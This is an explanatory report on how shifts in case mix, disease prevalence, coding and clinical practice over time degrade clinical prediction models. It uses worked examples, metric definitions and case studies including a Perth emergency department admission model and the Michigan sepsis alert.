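# How changes in patients, coding and disease prevalence over the years affect clinical machine learning models

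## What does it mean for clinical data to shift over time?

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, or will suffer some event later, from facts the clinic already holds. These facts, such as age, blood results, diagnosis codes and the pixels of a scan, are called features and written X. The outcome, written Y, is 1 if the patient has the disease or suffers the event and 0 otherwise. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients, whose outcomes they know, and hospitals then use it on patients who arrive later, sometimes much later. For example, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, fitted a model to predict at triage which emergency department visitors would need a bed. They fitted it to visits from 2016 and 2017 at a hospital in Western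 Australia, then ran it unchanged on the visits of 2018 to 2023.

A clinical machine learning model relies on the assumption that later patients come from the same distribution as earlier ones, and the usual check does not test this. If developers test the model on a random fifth of their records, the test patients come from the same years, wards and coding rules as the training patients. Temporal validation does test the assumption, because it uses patients from a later period. But Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that one such test shows only how the model performs at that time, because populations, treatments and measurement procedures keep changing. Any difference between the training data and the data on which the model is later used is called distribution shift, or dataset shift.

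### What the records hold

Most of the evidence comes from electronic health records (hospitals' running files on their patients), cancer registries and imaging archives. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital from age, sex, ethnic group and the codes for each admission's diagnoses and procedures. Their data came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of more than 40,000 patients whom one Boston hospital treated between 2008 and 2019. To protect patients, the database gives admission dates only within three-year bands, so the year that researchers assign to an admission may be off by one in either direction.

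Health records document care as well as disease. A blood result appears only if someone ordered the test, and a missing result may mean that the patient was healthy or the ward was busy. Insurance claims list what providers billed for. They cover a patient's care across hospitals and clinics, but only while the patient stays enrolled. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) used claims for over 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Its models used more than 15,000 features covering the previous 30 days to predict whether a given diagnosis, procedure or abnormal laboratory result would occur in the next three months.

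A cancer registry records each tumour diagnosed in a region or country, typically with the date, organ, cell type, stage, first treatment and survival. The entries are less detailed than a hospital file, but they can go back decades. Outcomes can take years to arrive, because five-year survival can only be confirmed after five years. This delay between a prediction and its true outcome is called label lag.

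Imaging archives store scans with details of the equipment and a label that often comes from a radiologist's reading, and both the details and the label can be misleading. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases with similar patient traits, scanner models and order priorities, its AUROC fell to 0.52. In another study they cite, seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52.

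### Two factorisations and three shifts

Write P(X, Y) for the joint distribution of features and outcomes, that is, how often each combination occurs. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Starting with P(X) means drawing a patient from the current mix and then drawing an outcome according to that patient's risk. Starting with P(Y) means first drawing whether the patient is ill and then drawing the findings that ill or healthy patients tend to show. Both descriptions hold for any data, but which part can be expected to stay the same when circumstances change depends on whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) places medical diagnosis among the problems where the outcome causes the features, because disease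 causes symptoms. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives an example of each direction. Predicting a future heart attack from age and cholesterol goes from cause to effect, whereas recognising a current one from chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram goes from effect to cause.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, in whom the same findings still lead to the same diagnosis. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes more common during an outbreak, but infected patients look much the same as before. Conditional shift is a change in P(Y|X), the risk for a patient with given characteristics. According to *Developing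 medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*, a model that predicts death from COVID-19 and was fitted before vaccination would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people were vaccinated.

To see how the three relate, suppose a model predicts death within a year from a single feature, whether the patient is over 70. In each later situation below, the death rate has risen from 4% to 6%.

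| Situation | Share over 70 | Risk at 70 or under | Risk over 70 | Death rate | Average risk from the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training years | 25% | 2% | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Label shift | 25.8% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 6% | 4.1% |
| Conditional shift | 25% | 2% | 18% | 6% | 4% |

A hospital that tracked only its death rate could not tell these situations apart. The old model remains accurate for both age groups under covariate shift, but it underestimates the risk of death under the other two.

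In the training years, 62.5% of the patients who died were over 70, compared with 23.4% of the survivors. In the label shift row, both percentages stay the same and only the number of deaths changes. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies every patient's odds of death by the same factor, here 1.53, so a simple adjustment called prior correction can correct for it. Label shift therefore also changes P(Y|X), but the term conditional shift is most useful for changes in P(Y|X) that no such common factor explains.

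A steady prevalence does not prove that the data are stable either. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) notes that the risk given some features can change while the overall frequency of the disease does not. If the risk in the example rose to 3% among younger patients and fell to 7% among older ones, the death rate would remain exactly 4%. Monitoring only the features can also miss a shift, since the training and conditional shift rows have identical age distributions. Tasche (2023) calls estimating the new prevalence from unlabelled patients an ill-posed problem, because many joint distributions share the same distribution of features. Analysts usually assume either covariate shift or label shift on causal grounds, but they need at least some recent outcomes to confirm that choice.

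Some published definitions are stricter than these, and others are looser. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for problems in which the features cause the outcome, and for those problems they define "concept shift" as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays fixed. Fernández-Narro and colleagues count any change in P(X) as covariate shift and any change in P(Y) as prior probability shift, regardless of what else changes. Under their definitions, the covariate shift row of the table would count as both.

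### Real changes mix the types

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the cases in which both factors change together, which they considered rarer than pure shifts and impossible to solve. These cases are difficult, but the claim that they are rarer fits poorly with clinical data. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a study of kidney injury in US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, where the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% between 2003 and 2012. Over the same years, the patient population became older, and more patients had a history of diabetes or cancer. We would expect these changes to increase kidney injury, so they can hardly explain the fall. Something about the risk itself, or about care, must have changed too.

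Changes in record-keeping inherently combine more than one type of shift. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for a change in when and what clinicians record. Suppose a ward used to measure lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, only in patients who looked very ill, and now measures it in everyone. Even though the patients and their illnesses are the same, the typical recorded lactate is lower, and having a result no longer indicates that a doctor was worried about the patient. Both the observed P(X) and the risk given the observed features have changed.

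The type of shift also depends on which features the model uses. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), which concerns the recurrence of colorectal cancer that has spread to the liver, attributes conditional shift partly to differences in standards of care and partly to prognostic factors missing from the dataset, such as genomic alterations. If one of these alterations becomes more common, the change is a covariate shift for a model that includes it as a feature. If the model leaves it out, average outcomes change among patients with the same recorded features, which is a conditional shift.

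Sometimes only the way outcomes are recorded changes. Ji and colleagues give the hypothetical example of cancer screening starting at 45 instead of 50. A model trained before the change will tend to miss cancers in patients between those ages, because they were not screened in the training years. *Causality matters in medical imaging* describes the imaging counterpart, annotation shift, in which the same image would receive a different label under a different grading scale or from a less experienced reader.

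Any of these changes can be abrupt, gradual or seasonal. Coding changed abruptly when US hospitals replaced the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, with about 13,000 codes, with the tenth, which has about 68,000. Even after Fernández-Narro and colleagues merged the codes of both versions into broad common chapters, the MIMIC-IV years fell into two clusters, before and after the switch. The decline in kidney injury was gradual, and Guan and colleagues warn that such changes may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. Other changes are seasonal. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perth Children's Hospital averaged 214 emergency visits a day in August, the southern winter, and 161 in January. The paper suggests that seasonal demand may also change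 the mix of features. A developer who trains a model on summer patients and tests it on winter ones could easily mistake such a cycle for a lasting trend.

### Measuring what a shift does to a model

Two properties of a model matter most here. Discrimination is how well it ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Calibration is how closely its predicted risks match the observed frequencies of the outcome.

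The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. For example, a model might give risks of 0.8 and 0.4 to two patients who turn out to have a disease, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who don't. Of the six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the model orders all but 0.4 and 0.6 correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, not their size. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its risks by 100 would leave its AUROC of 0.91 unchanged, even though no woman would then seem to need advanced surgery.

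The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines precision, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and recall, the share of diseased patients whom the model flags. A common approximation averages the precision at each point where another diseased patient is flagged as the threshold falls. For the five patients, this gives 1/1 and 2/3, an average of 0.83. Adding two more copies of each healthy patient makes the disease rarer and changes nothing else. The AUROC remains 0.83, but the precision values become 1/1 and 2/5, and their average drops to 0.70. According to *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), whether a metric should vary with prevalence depends on the context. For comparisons between years, this variation is mostly a nuisance, since a falling AUPRC may reflect only a rarer disease.

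The calibration intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the observed outcomes on the model's own predictions:

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). To find the intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates a. The ideal is 0, and a positive value means that the model's risks are too low on average. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, the intercept was 0.81. That multiplies the odds by about 2.25, so a prediction of 10% corresponds to a risk of about 20%. To find the slope, the analyst estimates b as well. The ideal is 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and a equal to 0, predictions of 90% and 10% should have been 75% and 25%. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, so the spread of its risks was about right.

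The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome. For the five patients, the squared differences are 0.04, 0.36, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.17. A lower score is better, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence. A useless model that gives everyone the average risk scores 0.25 when half the patients have the disease and 0.09 when a tenth do. A Brier score can therefore improve over the years just because the outcome has become less common.

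To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the analyst groups patients by predicted risk, finds the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. If 80 patients have an average prediction of 10% and an observed frequency of 15%, and another 20 have 50% and 40%, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. The result depends on how the analyst draws the groups, and it doesn't show whether predictions were too high or too low. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the ADNEX guidance, includes neither the ECE nor the Brier score among its essentials. It recommends the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome.

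Discrimination depends on P(X|Y) and calibration on P(Y|X), as van Amsterdam points out. In the age example, the old model has an AUROC of 0.70 in the training years, counting ties as half, and the same under label shift, which leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. Covariate shift lowers the AUROC to 0.68 and leaves calibration intact. Conditional shift raises it to 0.77, because age now separates the patients who die from the survivors more sharply, but the predicted risks are a third too low on average. Similarly, at the Western Australian hospital, the unchanged model's AUROC rose from 0.860 in the training period to an average of 0.875 over the next six years, while its ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.047.

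### The trouble with "concept drift"

In machine learning, concept drift usually means a change in P(Y|X), which this report calls conditional shift, but clinical papers often use the term differently. Williams, Sinha and colleagues define it in their paediatric study as "the temporal degradation of model performance", and in their other study as the effect of changing features on performance. *A survey on detecting healthcare concept drift in AI/ML models* treats it as a synonym for model drift or model decay. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) uses "dataset shift or concept drift" as a single term for every kind of change. Related terms are also used inconsistently. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* defines data drift by the model's underperformance. As early as 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues found authors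 who used "concept drift" for any dataset shift, and even one definition of covariate shift under which P(Y|X) changes, although the term usually means that P(Y|X) stays the same.

Precise terms matter because a change in the data and a fall in performance can occur separately. In the age example, the AUROC fell when P(Y|X) had not changed and rose when it had. A reader who learns only that a model suffered "concept drift" cannot tell whether patients' risks changed, the hospital began to see different patients, or someone only observed a lower score, and so cannot tell which repair is needed, since that depends on the cause.

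Separating cause from effect is the better practice, and *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* does this by treating dataset shift as a source of performance drift. In the rest of this report, performance drift means a change in a model's measured performance over time, whatever its cause, and conditional shift means a change in P(Y|X). Where a study reports "concept drift", the term used here depends on what the study measured.

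## How does a changing patient population alter a model's performance?

Under covariate shift, only the mix of patients a hospital treats (its case mix) changes. Suppose the risk of dying within a year is 2% for patients under 65 and 10% for those 65 and over, and the older group grows from 30% to 50% of all patients. The death rate then rises from 4.4% (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%) to 6.0% (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10%).

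As in the earlier example, a model that uses age stays calibrated because its average prediction rises with the death rate. A model that ignores age predicts the average death rate in the training data, 4.4%, for every patient. Among the new patients, it predicts 27% fewer deaths than occur, and its calibration intercept is 0.33 instead of 0.

For patients with features x, a model's error is the gap between its prediction and their true risk, |f(x) − P(Y=1|x)|. The overall calibration error is the average of this gap over all patients. Van Amsterdam proves that if the gap is zero for every kind of patient in the training data, the average is also zero for any new mix of the same kinds of patients.

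This condition is stricter than the usual calibration check, which only compares a prediction with the outcome rate among all patients who received it. In the training years, the model without age passes the usual check because 4.4% of the patients with a prediction of 4.4% died. But its predictions are wrong for both age groups, by 2.4 and 5.6 percentage points, and these errors cancel only while the age mix stays at 70 to 30.

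### Why the AUROC falls when no risk has changed

The age model's AUROC again drops from 0.70 to 0.68. AUROC can be calculated from random pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, with pairs in the same age group counting as half. In the training years, the patient who died is in the older group and the survivor in the younger group in 49% of pairs, the reverse is true in 9%, and both are in the same group in 42%. After the shift, the figures are 43%, 8% and 49%. AUROC falls because there are now many more older survivors, whom the model cannot distinguish from the older patients who died.

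Refitting the model would not help, because it would produce the same risks of 2% and 10%, so a lower AUROC does not necessarily mean that the model has become wrong. The AUROC would also fall, to 0.63, if the older group shrank to 10% of patients, because a model ranks patients better when their risks differ more. The validation guide *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* also notes that the AUROC depends on the case mix.

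Some evidence for van Amsterdam's theory comes from outside worked examples. The theory implies that a change in case mix should affect the AUROC more in prognostic models, which mostly predict effects from causes, than in diagnostic ones. In 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models, the variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times larger for the prognostic models. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no measure of calibration, so the theory's predictions about calibration remain untested there.

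An analyst who sees a lower AUROC needs to know whether the change in patients or the model's errors are responsible. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, compare the observed AUROC with a model-based one, which is the AUROC the model would have on the new patients if its predicted risks were correct. To calculate it, the analyst simulates each new patient's outcome at least 100 times, using the predicted risk as the probability, and computes the AUROC from the simulated outcomes. In the age example, the model-based AUROC is 0.68, the same as the observed value, so the case mix explains the whole fall.

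Nieboer and colleagues simulated two situations. In the first, the patients became more alike and the effect of the single feature stayed the same. The AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the model-based value was also about 0.88. In the second, the patients became more varied but the feature's effect weakened by a third. The AUROC stayed at 0.92, but the model-based value was 0.96. The greater variety of patients had kept the AUROC from falling even though the model's coefficient was now wrong.

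They also tested a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, motor response and pupil reactions. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the trial used for training and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. Two of these studies had nearly the same AUROC for different reasons. In one, the AUROC was 0.68 and the model-based value was 0.69, so the patients were more like one another than those in the training trial. In the other, the AUROC was 0.69 but the model-based value was 0.77, which suggests the model's coefficients were wrong. *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (2020) extends the comparison to the full ROC curve.

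### When covariate shift does harm

The model without age fails because it omits a feature that affects risk and whose distribution has changed. A model can also fail because it includes the right feature in the wrong form. Suppose the older group's 10% risk is an average of 6% for patients aged 65 to 79, who make up two thirds of the group, and 18% for those aged 80 or over. A model whose only age input is whether a patient is 65 or over predicts 10% for all of them. If patients aged 80 or over grow to half of the group, its average risk rises to 12%, but the model still predicts 10%.

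Statisticians call such a model misspecified, because no choice of coefficients would give every patient the correct risk. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) treats misspecification as the more likely case in practice.

Even a correctly specified model estimates risk from a limited number of patients, and its estimates are most accurate for the kinds of patients that were common in the training data. If those data include only 100 older patients, of whom about ten die, the estimate of their risk could easily be anywhere from 4% to 16%. This error matters more once older patients make up half of the hospital's intake.

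The worst case is a patient unlike any in the training data. If a hospital had treated only people under 65, a model trained on its records could predict the risk at 80 only by extrapolating. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model developed on adults and then used on children. Van Amsterdam's proof assumes that this case does not occur.

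### Importance weighting

The standard correction for covariate shift is to refit the model on the old records and count each one according to how common such patients have become. The importance weight of a patient with features x is

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

In the example, the weight is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for younger patients and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 for older ones. The weighted death rate in the old records is 0.7 × 0.71 × 2% + 0.3 × 1.67 × 10% = 6.0%, so the refitted model without age predicts 6.0% for everyone, which is correct on average but still wrong for both groups. To calculate the weights, the hospital needs the new patients' ages but not their outcomes.

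Weighting doesn't change the estimates of the model that uses age. They remain 2% and 10% because all patients in an age group have the same weight. This agrees with work going back to Shimodaira in 2000, which, according to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), suggests that such models need weighting only when they are misspecified. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of correctly specified models, ordinary fitting is optimal and needs fewer records than weighted fitting.

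With many features, counting patients of each kind is impossible. Steingrimsson and colleagues instead pool the old and new patients and fit a second model that estimates each patient's probability of being new. The importance weight is proportional to the odds of being new. These weights can also be used to estimate how well a model will perform on the new patients before their outcomes are known. Both uses assume that P(Y|X) has not changed and that every kind of new patient could have occurred in the old data.

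Without that overlap, the method fails. If the old records contain no older patients, P_old(x) is zero and there is nothing to weight. If 1% of the old patients were older, each would get a weight of 50, and a few people would determine the result. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, measure the loss with the effective sample size, as a share of the n records:

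ESS = (Σw)² / (n Σw²)

In the original example, 1,000 weighted records carry about as much information as 840 unweighted ones (84%). If only 1% of the original patients were older, they would carry about as much as 40 (4%). The estimate for older patients, who make up half of the new population, would then depend on ten people, of whom perhaps one died.

Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features can never increase the effective sample size, and it usually shrinks. If ten independent features each shifted as much as age does in the example, the effective sample size would be 17% of the actual one, and with twenty features it would be 3%. This shrinkage is a serious obstacle to weighting for models built on thousands of diagnosis codes. Maia Polo and Vicente recommend reducing the number of features before weighting.

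Elayan and colleagues tried weighting on a Swedish registry of 166,394 heart attack patients, 351 of whom had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge, the outcome being predicted. They compared a weighted model with one that used recent patients alone, and judged both by the calibration slope after correcting for overfitting. When the case mix had changed partially and recent patients were few, weighting did best, with a slope of 0.98. When there were enough recent patients, it did slightly worse than recent data alone, at 0.92 against 0.95. Under what they call complete case-mix shift, the two methods performed about equally, with slopes of 0.77 when recent patients were few and 0.94 when there were enough. So weighting is mainly useful when the old patients still resemble the new ones and new outcomes are scarce. The frequency of cardiac arrest had also changed, not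 just the covariates, and they had to add a separate term for it.

### A Perth emergency department, 2016 to 2023

In real records, the cause of a loss of performance is harder to establish. Williams and colleagues, for example, built a model to predict admissions from an emergency department in Perth, Western Australia, that treats adults and children. They trained it on 133,814 visits and tested it quarter by quarter on 455,496 later ones. Its features included age, urgency category, presenting complaint and the time since the patient's last visit and last admission. They also tested two versions that they retrained on all visits to date, one every quarter and the other every half-year.

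| | Training period | Unchanged model, 2018–2023 | Retrained half-yearly | Retrained quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Daily bed error | 0.04 | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

The daily bed error is the difference between the number of admissions the model predicts for a day and the actual number, averaged over a quarter. It ranged from 0.47 to 13.1 beds for the unchanged model. Retraining nearly halved the average error, but the error still grew over the years. Williams and colleagues found no difference between the two retraining schedules.

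The features had shifted. The presenting complaint changed most. Its population stability index, which measures how far a distribution has moved, exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter, and Williams and colleagues treat values above that level as substantial drift. The time since the last emergency visit showed moderate drift in 2018 and 2019 and high drift in most quarters after 2020. Average age rose by 1.7 years between 2018 and 2023, and the average triage category fell by 0.2, towards greater urgency, but both stayed below 0.1 on the index. A classifier trained to tell the test years from the training years reached an AUROC of 0.701, well above chance.

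Williams and colleagues conclude that covariate drift "meaningfully degraded calibration but not discrimination". They found that the features shifted and calibration worsened over the same years, but this does not establish that the shift caused the worse calibration, because P(Y|X), the chance of admission for a patient with given features, may also have changed.

One of several signs that P(Y|X) changed is that the two retrained models ranked patients better than the unchanged model. All three were tested on the same visits, so a difference in case mix cannot explain the gain. If P(Y|X) had stayed constant and the original model had captured it well, training on newer outcomes would have added little. However, part of the gain may come simply from more data, because the training set had more than quadrupled by the end.

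The admission rates also fit poorly with a pure covariate shift. Over the eight years, the hospital admitted 14% of children under 16 and 63% of patients over 85. It admitted 52% of patients in triage category 2, 35% in category 3 and 18% in category 4. Because the rate differs by roughly 17 percentage points between adjacent categories, the shift towards more urgent categories should alone have raised overall admissions by about three points between 2018 and 2023, and the older patients should have raised them further. The overall rate rose by only 0.7 points, from 31.8% to 32.5%, after falling as low as 28.1% in 2022. Either changes in other features lowered it or similar patients had become less likely to be admitted. Nurses may also have begun to triage the same patients as more urgent, which would lower the admission rate within each category.

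*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) makes this reasoning more exact with a method from a different field, which splits a change in prevalence into two main parts. The first is the change in the old model's average prediction between the old and new populations, which reflects the change in features. The second is the difference between the average predictions of a newly fitted model and the old model on the new population, which reflects the change in P(Y|X). A remainder covers the models' own average errors. In the age example, the first part is 1.6 points and the second is zero. In the paper's surveys of American school students, the two parts had opposite signs in three of the four later years. The old score's AUROC barely changed, but the score overestimated average risk in three of those four years.

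The published Perth figures allow a rough version of this calculation. The department saw about 208 patients a day in the test years, so an error of 7.42 beds is 3.6% of visits. If the definition of bed error is taken literally, the old model predicted too many admissions, at about 33.6% of visits. The actual rate was 30.0% in the test years and 30.7% in the training years. The change in features would then have raised the expected rate by about 3 points, and something else would have lowered it by 3.6.

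That "something else" is probably largely a change in P(Y|X). The worst quarter, the first of 2022, coincided with Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave, when the illnesses behind a complaint and the availability of beds may have changed. But flaws in the model could also contribute. The training procedure added synthetic examples of admission, the rarer outcome, to balance the two outcomes, and this can distort predicted risks. If the case mix then moved towards patients whose risk the model already estimated poorly, calibration would worsen without any change in P(Y|X). The claim about covariate drift may therefore be partly right, but the study does not establish it. A direct test would compare admission rates across years among patients with the same complaint, urgency, age and recent history.

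Some of the shift in features may not reflect a change in the patients. When a patient had no earlier visit on record, Williams and colleagues set the time since the last visit to three years. If the hospital's searchable history grew longer, fewer patients would have been given this value, even if people returned no more often than before. Ji and colleagues found a clearer example in insurance claims, where 781 features changed in frequency between 2019 and 2020. Diagnoses of diabetes and high blood pressure became less common, but prescriptions for the drugs that treat them became more common. Patients were probably as ill as before but seeing their doctors less.

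### The Michigan sepsis alert

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert used a model developed by the software company Epic Systems. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, is the primary account. The chair of the hospital committee that made the decision co-wrote it.

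The letter attributes the "spurious alerting" to changes in patients' demographic characteristics during the COVID-19 pandemic, which sounds like covariate shift. It also states that the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had fundamentally changed, which is a conditional shift. Many patients now had a fever because of a virus, so a fever was weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis than before. Ji and colleagues cite the case but repeat only the demographic explanation.

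*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission because nurses had complained of too many. According to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis within six hours, and Michigan's threshold for an alert was 6.

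Wong and colleagues compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

The loss of healthier patients explains only part of this. If the hospitals had lost only patients who triggered no alerts, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 and the share would have reached 14%. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from patients with higher scores than those they replaced. These patients may have been at greater risk of sepsis, in which case the model was responding correctly to a sicker population. Or the model may have flagged COVID-19 as bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's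 accuracy, and it is impossible to tell from the alert counts which explanation is right. Researchers would need to know how many of the patients with alerts later developed sepsis.

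## How does a change in disease prevalence alter predictions?

Under label shift, only the prevalence of a disease changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives seasonal flu as an example. Fever and cough may be as common among flu patients in July as in January, but a patient with both is much less likely to have flu in July. A model fitted to winter records would overestimate the risk of flu in summer. If nothing else has changed, a short formula corrects every prediction.

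### Prior correction

Write π for the prevalence, P(Y=1). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with features x has the disease are

P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x) = [P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how much more often these features occur in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Label shift leaves it unchanged by definition, so only the prevalence odds, π / (1 − π), can move. Dividing the equation for the new population by the one for the old population gives the prior correction:

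new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

Suppose 10% of the patients in the training data had the disease, but only 5% of a hospital's current patients do. The odds of disease have fallen from 1/9 to 1/19, so the hospital should multiply each patient's predicted odds by 9/19, or about 0.47. For a patient with a predicted risk of 30%, this lowers the odds from 0.43 to 0.20, which is a risk of about 17%. The correction roughly halves small risks but reduces large ones by a smaller proportion. For example, 2% becomes about 1%, while 80% becomes about 65%.

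On the logit scale, the correction adds the same constant to every prediction, here ln(0.47) = −0.75. A model that was perfectly calibrated at the old prevalence would therefore have a calibration intercept of −0.75 at the new one, and its slope would still be 1.

The same formula can correct predictions from a model trained on a more even mix of ill and healthy patients than clinics see. Developers often train medical models this way, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. If half the training patients were ill and a tenth of the clinic's patients are, a raw prediction of 50% corresponds to a risk of 10%.

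### Predictive values and thresholds

Suppose the hospital flags every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold. The flag has a sensitivity of 80%, so it catches 80% of patients with the disease, and a specificity of 90%, so it leaves 90% of patients without the disease unflagged. Each figure describes patients who share an outcome, so label shift does not affect it. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, gives the general rule that if P(X|Y) stays the same, so does the distribution of any score calculated from X among patients with a given outcome.

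The positive predictive value, which is another name for precision, does depend on prevalence. The table shows what happens among 1,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Flagged, with the disease | Flagged, without the disease | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, but the number of correct alarms falls by four fifths. The alert nurses receive would now be right about one time in seven, down from almost half the time.

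None of this would affect the AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence. Prior correction cannot change the AUROC either, because it keeps patients in the same order. Flores and colleagues describe the AUROC as measuring an ideally calibrated version of a model, not the risks the model produces.

The best threshold for the model's raw predictions also moves. If correct decisions carry no cost, treatment is worthwhile when a patient's risk exceeds

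harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed case)

If missing a case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the treatment threshold is 10%. After prevalence falls from 10% to 5%, a true risk of 10% corresponds to an uncorrected prediction of 19%. The hospital can correct the predictions and keep the threshold at 10%, or leave them uncorrected and raise the threshold to 19%. If it does neither, it will treat patients whose true risk is 5% to 10%.

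According to Flores and colleagues, a model that supports a single decision only needs to be calibrated in a range around the decision threshold, but uncertainty about prevalence widens that range. In their example, if prevalence could be between 5% and 10%, raw predictions from 10% to 19% need to be accurate. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns early oesophageal cancer, identifies recalibration, the decision rule and performance assessment as the steps where prevalence matters most in image analysis too.

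### A trial across four hospitals

In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tested prior correction on predictions of antibiotic resistance. Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic one to three days before the laboratory reports which drugs will work, so the researchers used 7.5 million results from four US medical centres to predict whether the bacteria would resist a given drug. Resistance is more common in some hospitals than in others. Their web tool therefore lets users enter the local rate and adjusts the predictions to it.

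They tested the adjustment by training models on data from three hospitals and applying them to the fourth, repeating this for each hospital. In five of the 20 combinations of hospital and model, the resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points. The adjustment reduced the expected calibration error in four of these five, and the average fell from 0.061 to 0.037. Over all 20 combinations, the average fell from 0.044 to 0.033.

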